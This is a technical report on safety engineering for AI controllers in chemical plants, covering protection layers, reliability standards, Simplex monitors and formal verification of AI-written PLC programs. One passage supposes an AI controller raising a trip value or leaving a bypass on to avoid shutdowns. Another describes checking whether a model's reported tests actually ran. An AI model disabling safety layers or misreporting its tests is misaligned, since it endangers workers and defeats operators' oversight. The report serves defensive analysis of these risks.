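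Process engineers may also miss such faults. The stricter formula for the feed valve, given earlier, has one. "Closed W reset" is true whenever "reset" is true, whatever the valve is doing. If the reset button jams in the pressed position, a controller that never closes the valve still satisfies the formula. Requiring "closed" to be true as well when the waiting period ends fixes this.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses this problem by having the model explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents. It also discusses a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. If the model mistranslates a sentence, its explanation could easily repeat the mistake, so concrete examples of how the process might behave over time are probably a better check. An engineer who can't read temporal logic can still look at a plot in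 which the temperature passes 145 °C, the reset button is down and the valve stays open, and say whether the specification should allow that behavior.

Formalising requirements can also improve them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues worked on a system that keeps people out of radiation areas at a German particle accelerator. Separate teams wrote the requirements, wrote the program and checked it. They report that writing the requirements formally helped the teams better understand what the program should do and reduced ambiguity. For the reactor, someone would at least have to decide how much coolant flow counts as "less".

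## What must already stand between a controller and an accident?

Engineers design a hazardous plant assuming that its ordinary controller will sometimes fail. A sensor can drift, a valve can stick, or an operator can enter the wrong set point. Engineers therefore add layers of protection, each meant to work even when the others have failed. An AI controller would operate in a plant that already has these layers, so the value of a proof about the AI depends on how much risk the layers leave.

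### The layers around the tank

The stirred tank's first three layers are the basic process control system, the alarm at 130 °C and the safety instrumented system, which trips at 145 °C and has its own shut-off valve in the feed line. If all three fail and the pressure rises, a mechanical relief valve opens without electricity or software. A low wall around the equipment, called a bund, holds any spill, and emergency crews deal with whatever escapes. The bund and the crews can reduce the harm from a release but can't prevent one.

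The automatic protection includes trips and interlocks. A trip acts when a measurement passes a limit, and HSE advises that it normally stay in force until someone resets it. An interlock blocks a command that could start an accident, such as opening the feed while the stirrer is off, and allows the command again once the danger has passed.

Layers in separate boxes can still fail from the same cause. If the control valve and the shut-off valve both need compressed air to close, one failed compressor disables both. A spring that shuts the valve when the air fails solves this. Emergency cooling is harder to protect because its pump needs power, so HSE counts the power supply as part of the safety system. HSE also recommends using different technologies for different layers and prefers simple solutions to complex ones.

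### How reliable must the shutdown be?

Engineers answer this question with a layers-of-protection analysis. They take one cause of an accident, estimate how often it occurs, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent layer fails when needed. The result is the expected frequency of the accident from that cause.

HSE's guidance gives typical failure rates. A company can't claim that an ordinary control system fails less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour (about 0.09 times a year) unless it treats the system as safety equipment. An operator in a well-designed control room fails to respond correctly about 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company might reduce that to 1 in 100.

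Suppose the tank's controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year and the alarm response fails 1 time in 10. The company will tolerate a burst vessel from this cause 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 20,000 years. The relief valve is too small for a full runaway, so it earns no credit. If P is the probability that the shutdown fails when needed, the company requires:

0.1 × 0.1 × P ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁵

P can therefore be at most 0.005, or 5 failures in 1,000 demands. Standards group such probabilities into safety integrity levels. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives these bands for equipment that acts only on demand:

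| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The tank needs a level 2 shutdown. The probability of failure is an average over time, since a stuck valve can go unnoticed until the next test. It also covers the whole chain from sensor to valve, so even a perfect program doesn't reach level 2 if the valve is unreliable.

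If the company can't take credit for the alarm, it has to remove the alarm's factor of 0.1 from the calculation. P can then be at most 0.0005, or 5 failures in 10,000 demands, which is level 3. The shutdown has to be ten times as reliable, which typically means adding sensors and valves so that it still works if one of them fails.

### What the control system may count for

Whether the alarm counts as protection depends on what it shares with the failed controller. In most plants, alarms appear on the control system's own screens, and IEC 61511 limits how much protection a company may attribute to that system. Ed Marszal, who sits on a committee that develops the standard, explains these limits in a podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis.

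A protective function in an ordinary control system can reduce the calculated risk by at most a factor of 10. A company may count two such functions if something outside the control system, such as a failed pump, caused the problem, but only one if the control system itself caused it. Each function must be separate enough from the cause, and from any other function counted, to achieve its reduction. Marszal's rule of thumb is to share only the central processor and to use different sensors, input cards, output cards and valves.

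The tank's alarm can therefore still be credited with its factor of 10 if it has its own thermometer and input card. If it shares the controller's thermometer and the reading sticks at 120 °C, the controller stops correcting and the alarm doesn't sound. A shared thermometer thus rules out any credit for the alarm, and the shutdown has to meet level 3.

Partial sharing has an intermediate effect. Suppose 10% of controller failures also disable the alarm. The shutdown then faces 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.019 demands a year instead of 0.01, so P can be at most 0.0026, which is still level 2 but with half the margin for error.

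A spare controller doesn't help much either. Many control systems have a backup that takes over when the main unit fails, but IEC 61511 does not treat the backup as independent of the main unit. The two share components and firmware, and the backup takes over only if the system detects the fault. Two copies of one neural network would be worse, since both would make the same mistake on the same input.

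AI could also cause protection layers that share no hardware to fail together. HSE describes how plants suppress minor alarms during a major disturbance so that operators can find the important ones. If the AI that runs the tank also decides which alarms to show, one error could open the feed and hide the warning. A company that gives one system both jobs should probably not count the alarm as an independent layer of protection.

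The standard already provides an occasion to check for this. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), companies must have a procedure for identifying changes that affect the requirements on the safety instrumented system, such as a redesign of the control system. Replacing a PID loop with an AI controller would surely qualify, so engineers would have to revisit the figure of 0.1 failures a year.

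### Gatekeepers and the Simplex design

Like an interlock, the gatekeeper in ARIA's original plan can block a command before it reaches the plant. An interlock applies a fixed rule, such as "no feed without stirring", while the gatekeeper uses a world model, so it can also block a small increase in feed that breaks no fixed rule but would leave too much unreacted material in the tank.

A gatekeeper also needs a fallback for when it blocks an action. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides one. It combines an untrusted high-performance controller with a simple, trusted backup and a monitor that switches between them. In the tank, the untrusted controller could be a neural network that maximises output, while the backup closes the feed and fully opens the coolant valve.

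The proof concerns the monitor and the backup. Let R be a set of states, all below 150 °C, in which the backup can keep the tank indefinitely under any disturbance the world model allows. Before each command takes effect, the monitor works out every state the tank could pass through before the next check. If all of them are in R, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over. A tank that starts in R therefore stays in R, because both the approved commands and the backup keep it there. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its commands, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI.

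The difficulty is finding R and knowing whether the tank is in it. R depends on the amount of unreacted feed as well as the temperature, so a tank at 120 °C could be well inside R or already outside it. The monitor has to estimate the feed from a heat balance because a thermometer doesn't measure it, and an error in the heat balance could make the monitor approve a dangerous command.

A trip depends less on the model. Engineers use the tank's maximum heating rate to choose the trip value, but the trip acts on the measured temperature, whatever caused the heating. To catch errors in the model, ARIA plans tools that check, while a system runs, whether new observations still fit the model. These tools could warn that the jacket is cooling less than expected, but someone would still have to decide what the plant should do next.

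IEC 61511 also limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for a Simplex design. If the monitor and backup run on the ordinary control system, the limit is a factor of 10, even if the proof is flawless. To claim more, the company would have to design and manage them as safety equipment, including the software that solves the heat balance. That is a much bigger job than certifying a device that compares one temperature with 145. For most plants, the sensible arrangement is probably a Simplex design within the control layer and a plain trip outside it.

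Some refineries already do something similar with fired heaters, which are furnaces that heat a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the safety instrumented system cuts off the fuel. Marszal explains that some companies delay this shutdown and have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first. The delay is acceptable because the tubes can usually survive for minutes or longer without flow. If the flow returns in time, the heater does not have to shut down.

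### Does a good shutdown system make a proof unnecessary?

A sceptic could argue that a proof about the AI adds cost without making anyone much safer, because the shutdown system already closes the feed at 145 °C whatever the AI does.

The calculation for the tank partly supports this. The 0.1 failures a year include broken sensors, stuck valves and power cuts. Suppose bad decisions by the controller cause a fifth of them. A perfect proof about those decisions would reduce the total from 0.1 to 0.08 a year. The permitted value of P would rise from 0.005 to about 0.006, but the company would still need a level 2 shutdown.

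But the same calculation assumes that the controller rarely causes trouble. Suppose an AI controller pushes the tank towards its limit every two months. Even if operators catch nine in ten of these episodes, the shutdown faces 0.6 demands a year, so P can be at most about 8 in 100,000, which is level 4. According to Primatech, the second edition of IEC 61511 dropped its additional requirements for level 4 functions because of a prevailing view that the level is too hard to achieve and maintain in process plants. A shutdown system that is adequate for a conventional controller could therefore be inadequate for an erratic one. Testing should reveal a problem that occurs every two months, but is much less likely to reveal one that occurs every ten years.

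The commercial reason for wanting a proof is to avoid needless shutdowns. After a fired heater trips, operators have to purge the firebox and relight the burners, and they may also have to restart a reactor or distillation column downstream. Restarts are also dangerous, as the Moerdijk explosion showed. A controller that provably stays away from the trip value would avoid the cost and danger of restarting. The proof would have to cover the trip value and not just the safe operating limit, because a controller that lets the tank reach 149 °C would stay within that limit but still trip the plant.

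Shared causes of failure weaken the sceptic's case further. Marszal gives the example of two sensors whose separate connections to the same fluid can clog at the same time. An AI that maximises yield might find operating conditions that leave deposits on both thermometers. It might also let more unreacted feed build up than the engineers assumed when they chose the trip value, and closing the feed at 145 °C would then be too late. A proof that the AI keeps the plant within the conditions the engineers designed the trip for would cover the unreacted feed, but it would cover the deposits only if the world model included them.

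Some hazards have no suitable trip. If a reaction forms a toxic by-product that only a laboratory can detect, no instrument can stop the feed in time. The controller then has to avoid the conditions that produce the by-product, and a proof that it does so is worth much more than it would be with a trip in place. Other hazards have a trip but no mechanical backup. Kenexis describes reactors that depend entirely on instruments and controls for protection, where the instruments often have to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000 or more, compared with 2,000 for the tank's alarm and shutdown together.

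The sceptic's argument fails if the AI can change the safety layer. An AI with access to the engineering software could raise the trip value to avoid interruptions, or leave a bypass switched on after maintenance. The obvious remedy is to deny it that access. IEC 61511 already requires companies to assess how attacks or human errors could compromise the safety instrumented system, and an AI controller's permissions belong in that assessment. Access control doesn't help when engineers use AI to design the trip logic, so they then need to verify the logic itself.

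For a known hazard with a fast, independent trip, a company would usually gain more safety by verifying the trip logic, or a Simplex monitor, than by trying to prove something about a large neural network. A proof about the AI is most valuable where shutdowns are expensive, where the trip depends on how the AI behaves, or where there is no trip.

### What standards and regulators require

Existing standards allow a company to run a reactor with an unproven AI controller, as long as other layers provide the necessary protection. IEC 61511 regulates the control system mainly by limiting how much risk reduction a company can claim for it. In February 2026, the IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, put on sale a collection of the standard's parts that still contains the 2016 edition of the main requirements, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

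AI inside the safety function, by contrast, falls under IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds. The published edition dates from 2010. The final vote on the first part of a new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the project entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

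An earlier draft, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, sorts AI software into three classes. Roughly speaking, existing safety methods are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are enough for class III. The draft covers class I without additions, and class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III software, though a company can still apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. A certificate that others can check might help a developer argue that a neural network belongs in class II. The final wording may differ.

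TS 22440 is the successor to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. That report describes risks and methods for three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment (as in the tank with an AI controller and an ordinary trip), and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that the first part of TS 22440 will turn these descriptions into requirements and will also cover AI that verifies safety functions. The part containing worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, so the new IEC 61508 could appear before engineers have all the documents they need to apply it to AI.

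European law on machines such as presses and robot arms has become less settled. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Machinery with AI safety components was also due to come under the AI Act's detailed rules for high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this plan in July 2026. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

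The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. Manufacturers can meanwhile follow standards written for the AI Act, but they point out that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. The delay extends beyond machinery, since the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products also start in August 2028.

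The July regulation also clarifies that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI intended solely for automation or for optimising performance doesn't qualify. This matches the process industry's distinction between control and protection and has the same weakness, because a controller sold only to raise output has no safety function by this test, even if its mistakes cause most of the demands on the shutdown system.

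The rules proposed for medicines are stricter. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition to its manufacturing rules. For critical uses, the draft would allow only fixed models that always give the same output for the same input, and would exclude generative AI and models that keep learning during operation. It would therefore rule out a bioreactor controller that adapts after every batch, but might allow a frozen neural network. Frozen models also make verification easier, because a certificate for one version of a network doesn't automatically cover the next.

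The joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, which is not legally binding, recommends keeping a human in the loop when AI controls equipment. This is reasonable, but the protection may be limited. By HSE's figures, an operator who responds to a clear alarm in a well-designed control room typically reduces the risk by a factor of 10. Someone who has approved hundreds of sensible AI recommendations before a dangerous one appears may well do worse.

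## What can be proved about a PLC program?

The logic behind a trip or an interlock is often a short PLC program, and such programs suit mathematical proof well. *What Is Special About PLC Software Model Checking?* (Darvas, Blanco Viñuela and Majzik) points out that PLC programs have no graphical interfaces or large data structures and allocate all their memory before they run. A computer can therefore often check every possible case, which is rarely practical for ordinary software. The check applies to the code itself, so it works the same way whether an engineer or a language model wrote it.

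### The scan cycle

A PLC repeats three steps while it runs. It reads all its sensors and stores the values, runs the program once from start to finish, and sends the results to the valves, motors and lamps. One pass through these steps is called a scan and typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds, according to *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026). The stored values don't change during a scan, so if the tank passes 145 °C just after the PLC has read the thermometer, the program reacts on the next scan.

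Mistakes in the order of instructions within a scan are hard to see. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) examines a stairwell-light program that ships with a commercial PLC board. Pressing a button should toggle the light. When the light is off, one instruction switches it on, but the next reads the new value and switches it off again in the same scan, so the button never turns the light on.

The IEC 61131-3 standard defines five languages for PLC programs. Ladder Diagram programs look like electrical relay circuits, and Function Block Diagram programs look like boxes joined by wires. Structured Text resembles the programming language Pascal. Instruction List is a lower-level text language, now deprecated. Sequential Function Chart programs show the steps of a process and the conditions for moving between them. Manufacturers have their own versions of these languages, and one program can mix several.

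### One line of code, eight cases

To prove something about a program, a tool first turns the program into a transition system. Each state is a possible set of values in the PLC's memory, and each transition is a change that one scan can make to those values. The change depends on the sensor readings, and the tool normally allows any possible reading on each scan.

Suppose one line of Structured Text controls the tank's feed valve:

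Feed := (Start OR Feed) AND NOT HighTemp

Start is true while the operator presses the start button, and HighTemp is true when the reading is above 145 °C. The Feed on the right is the value from the previous scan, which keeps the valve open after the operator lets go of the button. The requirement is that Feed and HighTemp are never both true at the end of a scan.

Now suppose a programmer puts the brackets in a different place:

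Feed := Start OR (Feed AND NOT HighTemp)

Three variables that can each be true (1) or false (0) give eight cases:

| Start | Old Feed | HighTemp | New Feed, first version | New Feed, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1 (violation)** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1 (violation)** |

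The first version gives 0 in all four rows where HighTemp is 1. The table covers every value the memory can hold, so the requirement holds after any number of scans. The second version fails whenever Start and HighTemp are both 1. In a one-scan counterexample, the feed is off, the tank is too hot and the operator presses Start. The line becomes 1 OR (0 AND NOT 1), which equals 1, so the valve opens.

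An ordinary test could easily miss this. If a tester presses the button, releases it and then raises the temperature, both versions close the valve.

The first version may not be good enough either. If the start button jams, the valve closes at high temperature but reopens as soon as the tank cools to 145 °C. The proof doesn't rule this out because the requirement doesn't include keeping the valve closed until a reset.

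### How tools check larger programs

Each extra true-or-false (Boolean) variable doubles the number of possible combinations of values. Fernández Adiego notes in *Use of formal methods to verify PLC code* that four Boolean inputs have 16 combinations, but four 16-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Model checkers, tools that check every behaviour of a model against a requirement, therefore avoid listing the cases one by one.

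Symbolic model checking describes a set of states with one formula. For example, "HighTemp is false" covers half the rows in the table, and would still cover half if the program had a hundred more variables. The tool starts with the PLC's state at power-up, adds every state that one scan can lead to, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. If none of these states breaks the requirement, the requirement always holds. The main weakness is that the formula can become too large for the computer to handle.

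Bounded model checking covers only a fixed number of scans. The tool chains together, say, 20 copies of the program, one per scan, and a solver searches for inputs that cause a violation. This is a fast way to find faults, but finding no violation in 20 scans doesn't rule out one on the 21st.

A method called k-induction extends the bounded check to all later scans. The tool first checks that the first k scans are safe. It then tries to show that any k safe scans in a row are followed by another safe one, whatever the memory contained at the start. For the first feed program, k = 1 is enough, and the table gives the full proof.

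K-induction can fail to prove a true requirement because it allows any memory contents at the start. Suppose two counters count the same pulses, and each switches on its output when it reaches 10. Both start at zero, so their outputs always agree. But k-induction also covers the case where the counters start at 5 and 9, which never happens. Both outputs then stay off until a pulse arrives, which can take any number of scans, and that pulse switches on only one of them.

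An engineer can fix this by supplying an invariant, a fact that holds after every scan, such as "the two counts are equal". Dantas and colleagues tested correct programs of this kind, and their k-induction tool proved none of them without such an invariant. A symbolic model checker, which checks only states that the PLC can reach, proved them all.

Timers enlarge the problem in two ways. A timer is a number that the PLC keeps from scan to scan, often with 32,768 possible values, so eight timers have more than 10³⁶ combinations. The result can also depend on how long each scan lasts. Dantas and colleagues applied bounded checking to a two-second deadline. With scans of exactly 10 milliseconds, the tool covered 201 scans in 32 seconds. When each scan could take anywhere from 10 to 30 milliseconds, it covered only 9 scans before reaching its 300-second limit.

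With suitable invariants, k-induction proved exact deadlines for timers of up to 20 seconds, each in under 0.2 seconds. This worked only for single timers. The method could prove a ten-second delay before a trip, but not a delay that depends on two timers in a row.

Some tools simplify the problem by assuming that the clock does not advance during each scan. Darvas and colleagues found this assumption acceptable in many cases but warn that it can hide real faults.

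### PLCverif in use

CERN, the particle physics laboratory, developed PLCverif, an open-source tool that translates PLC code into the input formats of existing model checkers. Engineers express a requirement either by writing an assertion, which is a logical condition in the code, or by filling in the blanks in a prewritten English sentence. If the requirement fails, PLCverif returns a sequence of inputs that makes the program violate it.

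Fernández Adiego describes its use on a fail-safe program for superconducting-magnet test benches. The program has about 2,000 lines and 240 Boolean inputs. The team wrote around 30 verification cases, and each assertion took one to two minutes to check on average. The inputs alone have nearly 2 × 10⁷² combinations, so a test rig that tried a billion a second would need more than 10⁵⁵ years to try them all.

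The number of combinations of settings and inputs is only a rough guide to how hard a program is to check. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, by Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, describes checks on parts of a system that keeps people away from the beam of the Super Proton Synchrotron, a CERN accelerator. The design document has 106 formulas for 29 software modules, and 16 access zones run the same program with different settings. One function, which checks that the doors and emergency handles are in a safe position, has about 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations. PLCverif proved all 16 of the function's cases in 41 seconds. Another function has fewer than 10⁹² combinations, but checking single assertions took 93 and 147 seconds. The state space became a serious obstacle for some functions with far more settings and inputs.

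In *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications*, Fernández, Darvas and colleagues checked a program at the ITER fusion project that lets operators override an interlock, for example during maintenance. To prevent accidental overrides, the control-room software and the PLC must exchange three pairs of messages in the right order within a time limit. The program has about 1,500 lines and more than 150 variables. Symbolic checking of one requirement took 29 seconds, but only after automatic simplification and some manual changes, such as using smaller integers. Each manual change could make the model stop matching the program. A bounded checker found counterexamples to other requirements in a couple of seconds without simplification.

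### Were the faults in the code or the requirements?

The faults were in both the design documents and the programs. In the accelerator's protection system, one assertion about switching the beam on failed because the formula in the design document lacked a variable. Another failed because the program lacked some of the conditions for releasing an access key, and the engineers corrected the program before the system went into service. Fernández Adiego also reports faults of both kinds, some in well-tested systems already in production.

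The first ITER requirement was that the PLC should acknowledge a correct opening message. It failed because it didn't allow for messages addressed to a different PLC, communication faults or times when the interlock override function was disabled. It still failed after the team excluded these cases. Other counterexamples showed that an override could go through after messages arrived in the wrong order, or after the operator had asked to abort it. The team published before the experts had decided whether these were faults in the program, the requirements or the verification.

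Incomplete requirements are the most common discrepancy in CERN's PLC projects, according to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues. In these cases the program did what the engineers wanted, but the formal requirement was wrong or left something out. In a typical example, one rule switches an output on, another switches it off, and neither has priority if both apply. The tank has the same conflict when Start and HighTemp are both true. Many such discrepancies would not have caused an accident with the existing program, but a later programmer could follow the written requirement and introduce a real fault.

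The 2025 study at GSI, the German accelerator laboratory, also had to deal with code that nobody on the project could read. GSI's personnel access system used several ready-made functions from Siemens, which hides how they work. One of them, FDBACK, raises an error if a device's feedback signal doesn't match its command in time.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues read the documentation for a piece of unpublished Siemens code, ran the code in the Siemens simulator and recorded how its outputs changed. They then wrote a replacement of about 100 lines and used PLCverif to check it against six recorded sequences of 25 scans each. The replacement could still differ from the original in a situation they did not simulate, so the proof of the whole program depends partly on testing. Siemens could remove this doubt by publishing the code or a precise description of it.

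### The ESBMC-PLC tools

Ladder diagrams account for more than 60% of installed PLC programs in North American and Japanese manufacturing, according to Dantas and colleagues. PLCverif can check ladder diagrams exported from Siemens software, but not those in PLCopen XML, an open file format. In 2026 Dantas's team, from the University of Manchester and the Federal University of Amazonas, described a series of tools that translate PLCopen XML ladder diagrams for ESBMC, an existing model checker that offers bounded checking and k-induction.

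The June version, ESBMC-PLC+, also accepts Structured Text, which the open-source compiler MATIEC first translates into C code. It doesn't accept function block diagrams or sequential function charts. Unlike PLCverif, it can't check open-ended requirements such as "the motor eventually starts".

ESBMC-PLC+ gave the expected verdicts on 18 small benchmark programs. On programs with two timers, it took less than 0.2 seconds, while nuXmv, one of the model checkers that PLCverif uses, took at least 85 seconds, roughly 400 to 2,000 times as long. On programs with eight timers, nuXmv didn't finish within two minutes.

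The team's later work makes this comparison less convincing. In July, *K-ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gave an executable definition of how ladder diagrams behave and compared it with the ESBMC-PLC translation on 13 programs. The verdicts agreed on ten, and all three disagreements came from errors in translating timers. ESBMC-PLC skipped the timer in a stairwell-light controller and certified the program as safe, although it broke its own requirement. In two versions of a traffic-light program, it let the timers' outputs take any value, which produced false alarms. Leaving timer outputs unconstrained also makes the calculation easier, so it may explain part of the speed advantage in June.

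The October version is much more careful. It rejects programs it can't translate faithfully, with one known exception. The team proved by hand that, under stated assumptions, one pass through the translated program matches one scan of the original. The tool can also compare each translation with the C code that MATIEC produces from the same diagram. Dantas and colleagues tried this on 413 ladder programs from GitHub. The tool accepted 115. The comparison ran on 104 and found no differences, but it covers only one scan at a time, so it could miss an error that depends on a timer's earlier state.

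On a benchmark of 241 program variants, the October version proved 127 safe, found 90 violations and refused 17. It also reported the remaining 7 as safe, but those verdicts depended on an arithmetic overflow, so the team didn't count them as correct. No verdict contradicted the benchmark's current answers, though the team had corrected one answer after an earlier run disagreed with it. PLCverif, using the symbolic checker NuSMV, gave the same verdicts on all 207 variants compared and never took more than two seconds, so speed is hardly a reason to prefer either tool for programs like these.

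These results are good evidence that the translation works for small interlocks, but weaker evidence about large plants, because the team wrote 217 of the 241 variants and had no programs from commercial environments. Only 13 of the 127 proofs involved timers or counters. The 104 programs from GitHub were also small, with a median of six contacts, coils and blocks. CERN's case studies are less systematic, but they involve real safety systems.

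### From the code to the tank

The same code can behave differently when the compiler or hardware changes. Darvas and colleagues found that, on the same PLC, an instruction to add 1 and 50,000 gave 50,001 with one Siemens development environment and −15,535 with another. A verifier that uses the wrong rule for an instruction can prove a property that the running program doesn't have.

*ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) shows how this could disable an alarm. A sensor reports the level in a tank as a number from 0 to 1,023, and the program multiplies it by 100 to calculate a percentage. The alarm should sound at 80%. The proof succeeds for a 32-bit controller, but a 16-bit controller can't hold a number above 32,767. At a reading of 898, when the tank is 88% full, the product, 89,800, wraps round to 24,264 and the program calculates 23%. The alarm can never sound on this controller,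 because the largest number it can hold corresponds to about 32%.

A single test on the real controller would expose this fault, but a test on an office computer might not. Such faults seem to be rare. When the researchers checked for 16-bit overflow in 123 programs written by other people, they got 54 warnings, all of them false. One warning depended on a sensor reading of −32,764, which the hardware can't produce. Limiting the readings to the range from 0 to 1,023 removed all 54 warnings. Even a proof about code can therefore need a small world model, in this case the range of a sensor.

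Most of what could go wrong with the tank still lies outside the proof:

| Outside the proof | How the tank could still overheat |
|---|---|
| Compiler | It turns a correct line of code into the wrong machine instructions |
| Firmware | The PLC freezes in the middle of a scan and holds the valve open |
| Wiring | The Feed output goes to the wrong valve |
| Sensors | The thermometer sticks at 120 °C, so HighTemp never becomes true |
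| Plant physics | Reactant already in the tank keeps reacting after the valve closes |
| Requirements | Nobody asked for the feed to stop when the coolant fails |

Engineers can address some of these separately. They can compare the compiled program with the source, as the ESBMC-PLC team did for its own translation, and trace the wiring before start-up. Many PLCs have a watchdog, a timer that detects when a scan has taken too long. The verifier can also contain errors, which is a good reason to run two that share little code.

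In most of these proofs, sensor readings can take any value at any time, so the temperature could jump from 120 to 200 °C between two scans, which no program could prevent. Ruling out that jump requires a model of the physics, with equations for how fast the tank can heat up.

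## Can AI write control programs that are safe in the plant?

Language models can write PLC programs in minutes, and model checkers can reject the faulty ones. One way to get safe control code is therefore to have the model keep trying until a checker accepts its program. The checker needs formal requirements, though, and in many of these systems a language model writes those too, so the program and its requirements can contain the same mistake.

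Suppose an engineer asks for a program that opens the tank's feed when an operator presses the start button and closes it when the temperature rises above 145 °C. The AI model writes the program in Structured Text, and a compiler returns any errors, such as an undeclared variable, for the AI model to correct. A model checker then checks the program against the formal requirements. If the program violates a requirement, the checker returns a counterexample, which the AI model uses to repair the program. The loop continues until every check passes or the AI model runs out of attempts.

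### Who writes the requirements?

Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues built an early version of this loop in *LLM4PLC* (2024). Their language model wrote the program as well as the formal model and requirements that the checker used. In a test on 40 files, the share of programs that compiled rose from 47% to 72%, but compiling doesn't show that a program is safe. A panel of PLC experts rated the correctness of GPT-4's code at 2.25 out of 10 without the loop and 7.75 with it. The team also used one program to operate a small automated warehouse in a tabletop model factory.

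*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divided the work among several language-model agents. If the user supplied no formal requirements, a language model wrote them. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) reports that, with GPT-4o, the system reached a "verifiable rate" of 68% on 16 easy tasks and 42.3% on seven medium ones.

*AutoPLC* (2024) addresses the differences between manufacturers' versions of Structured Text. The system looks up similar programs and the manufacturer's own functions before it writes the code. On software from Siemens and CODESYS, over 90% of its programs compiled, at an average of $0.13 per task. With Claude 3.5 alone, 27% compiled on the Siemens software and 58% on CODESYS. On the 23 Agents4PLC tasks, 78% of AutoPLC's programs passed formal verification.

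A pass rate means little if the requirements are wrong. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had PLC engineers audit the Agents4PLC benchmark, which had since grown to 117 tasks. The engineers initially found faults in the answer key for 43 tasks, and the team eventually revised 53. Some requirements contained wrong constants, some contradicted each other, so no program could meet them all, and some were true of every program, so they tested nothing.

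### Running the program as well as checking it

Tu and colleagues, who work mainly at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, built SemaPLC. The system reads the existing PLC project before writing code, so that the code uses the right signal names and function blocks. It then reviews the code against a checklist, compiles it, runs it with artificial sensor readings and compares the outputs with the requirement.

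SemaPLC cancels all earlier results whenever the model edits the program, because even a small edit can break something that worked before. It also checks the model's reports against the tool logs. If the model reports a successful test with no matching record in the logs, SemaPLC treats the test as not done.

In one task, based on a coking refinery, a setpoint had to be 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. SemaPLC's first program compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The fault showed up when the system simulated low flow, and the model corrected it.

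Across seven language models, SemaPLC passed an average of 72.6% of the 117 revised tasks, against 63.9% for Agents4PLC. But a program passes if the checker can prove 80% of its requirements. The average task has about five requirements, so a program can still pass if it breaks one of them, which in the tank could be the high-temperature trip.

The checker also couldn't settle any of the 174 requirements for a separate set of 32 programs with timers. This result is due to the verification tools used as much as to the programs, since other tools can prove some timer deadlines.

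Tu and colleagues also tested 65 tasks in which new code had to work inside a larger project. They scored each program by how closely its outputs matched those of a hidden reference program. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 out of 100, and the best competing system averaged 31.4. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, SemaPLC scored 65.4, only slightly above Agents4PLC at 63.6. The score leaves out alarm and fault outputs, so it is a poor measure of safety.

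The most useful result for other designers is probably the effect of running the code. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding these tests to the review and compilation raised the score from 43.7 to 54.1. Most of the gain came from getting more programs to run. The share of checks that failed because a program didn't build or run fell from 19.7% to 3.3%. Wrong outputs rose from 16.6% to 24.4% of checks, at least partly because more programs ran and produced outputs to compare.

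### Testing against a simulated machine

Artificial sensor readings still don't show how a machine responds. Suppose a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes more slowly than expected, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The program gave the right commands in the right order, but it should have waited for a sensor to confirm the grip.

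*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for finding such faults. After each scan, a simulator moves the machine according to the program's outputs and calculates the next sensor readings. The benchmark has 100 tasks, half about moving equipment and half about handling workpieces. Each task has several operating conditions, such as a fast or slow gripper, making 473 combinations of task and condition. The team based the tasks on 2,201 files from industrial automation projects.

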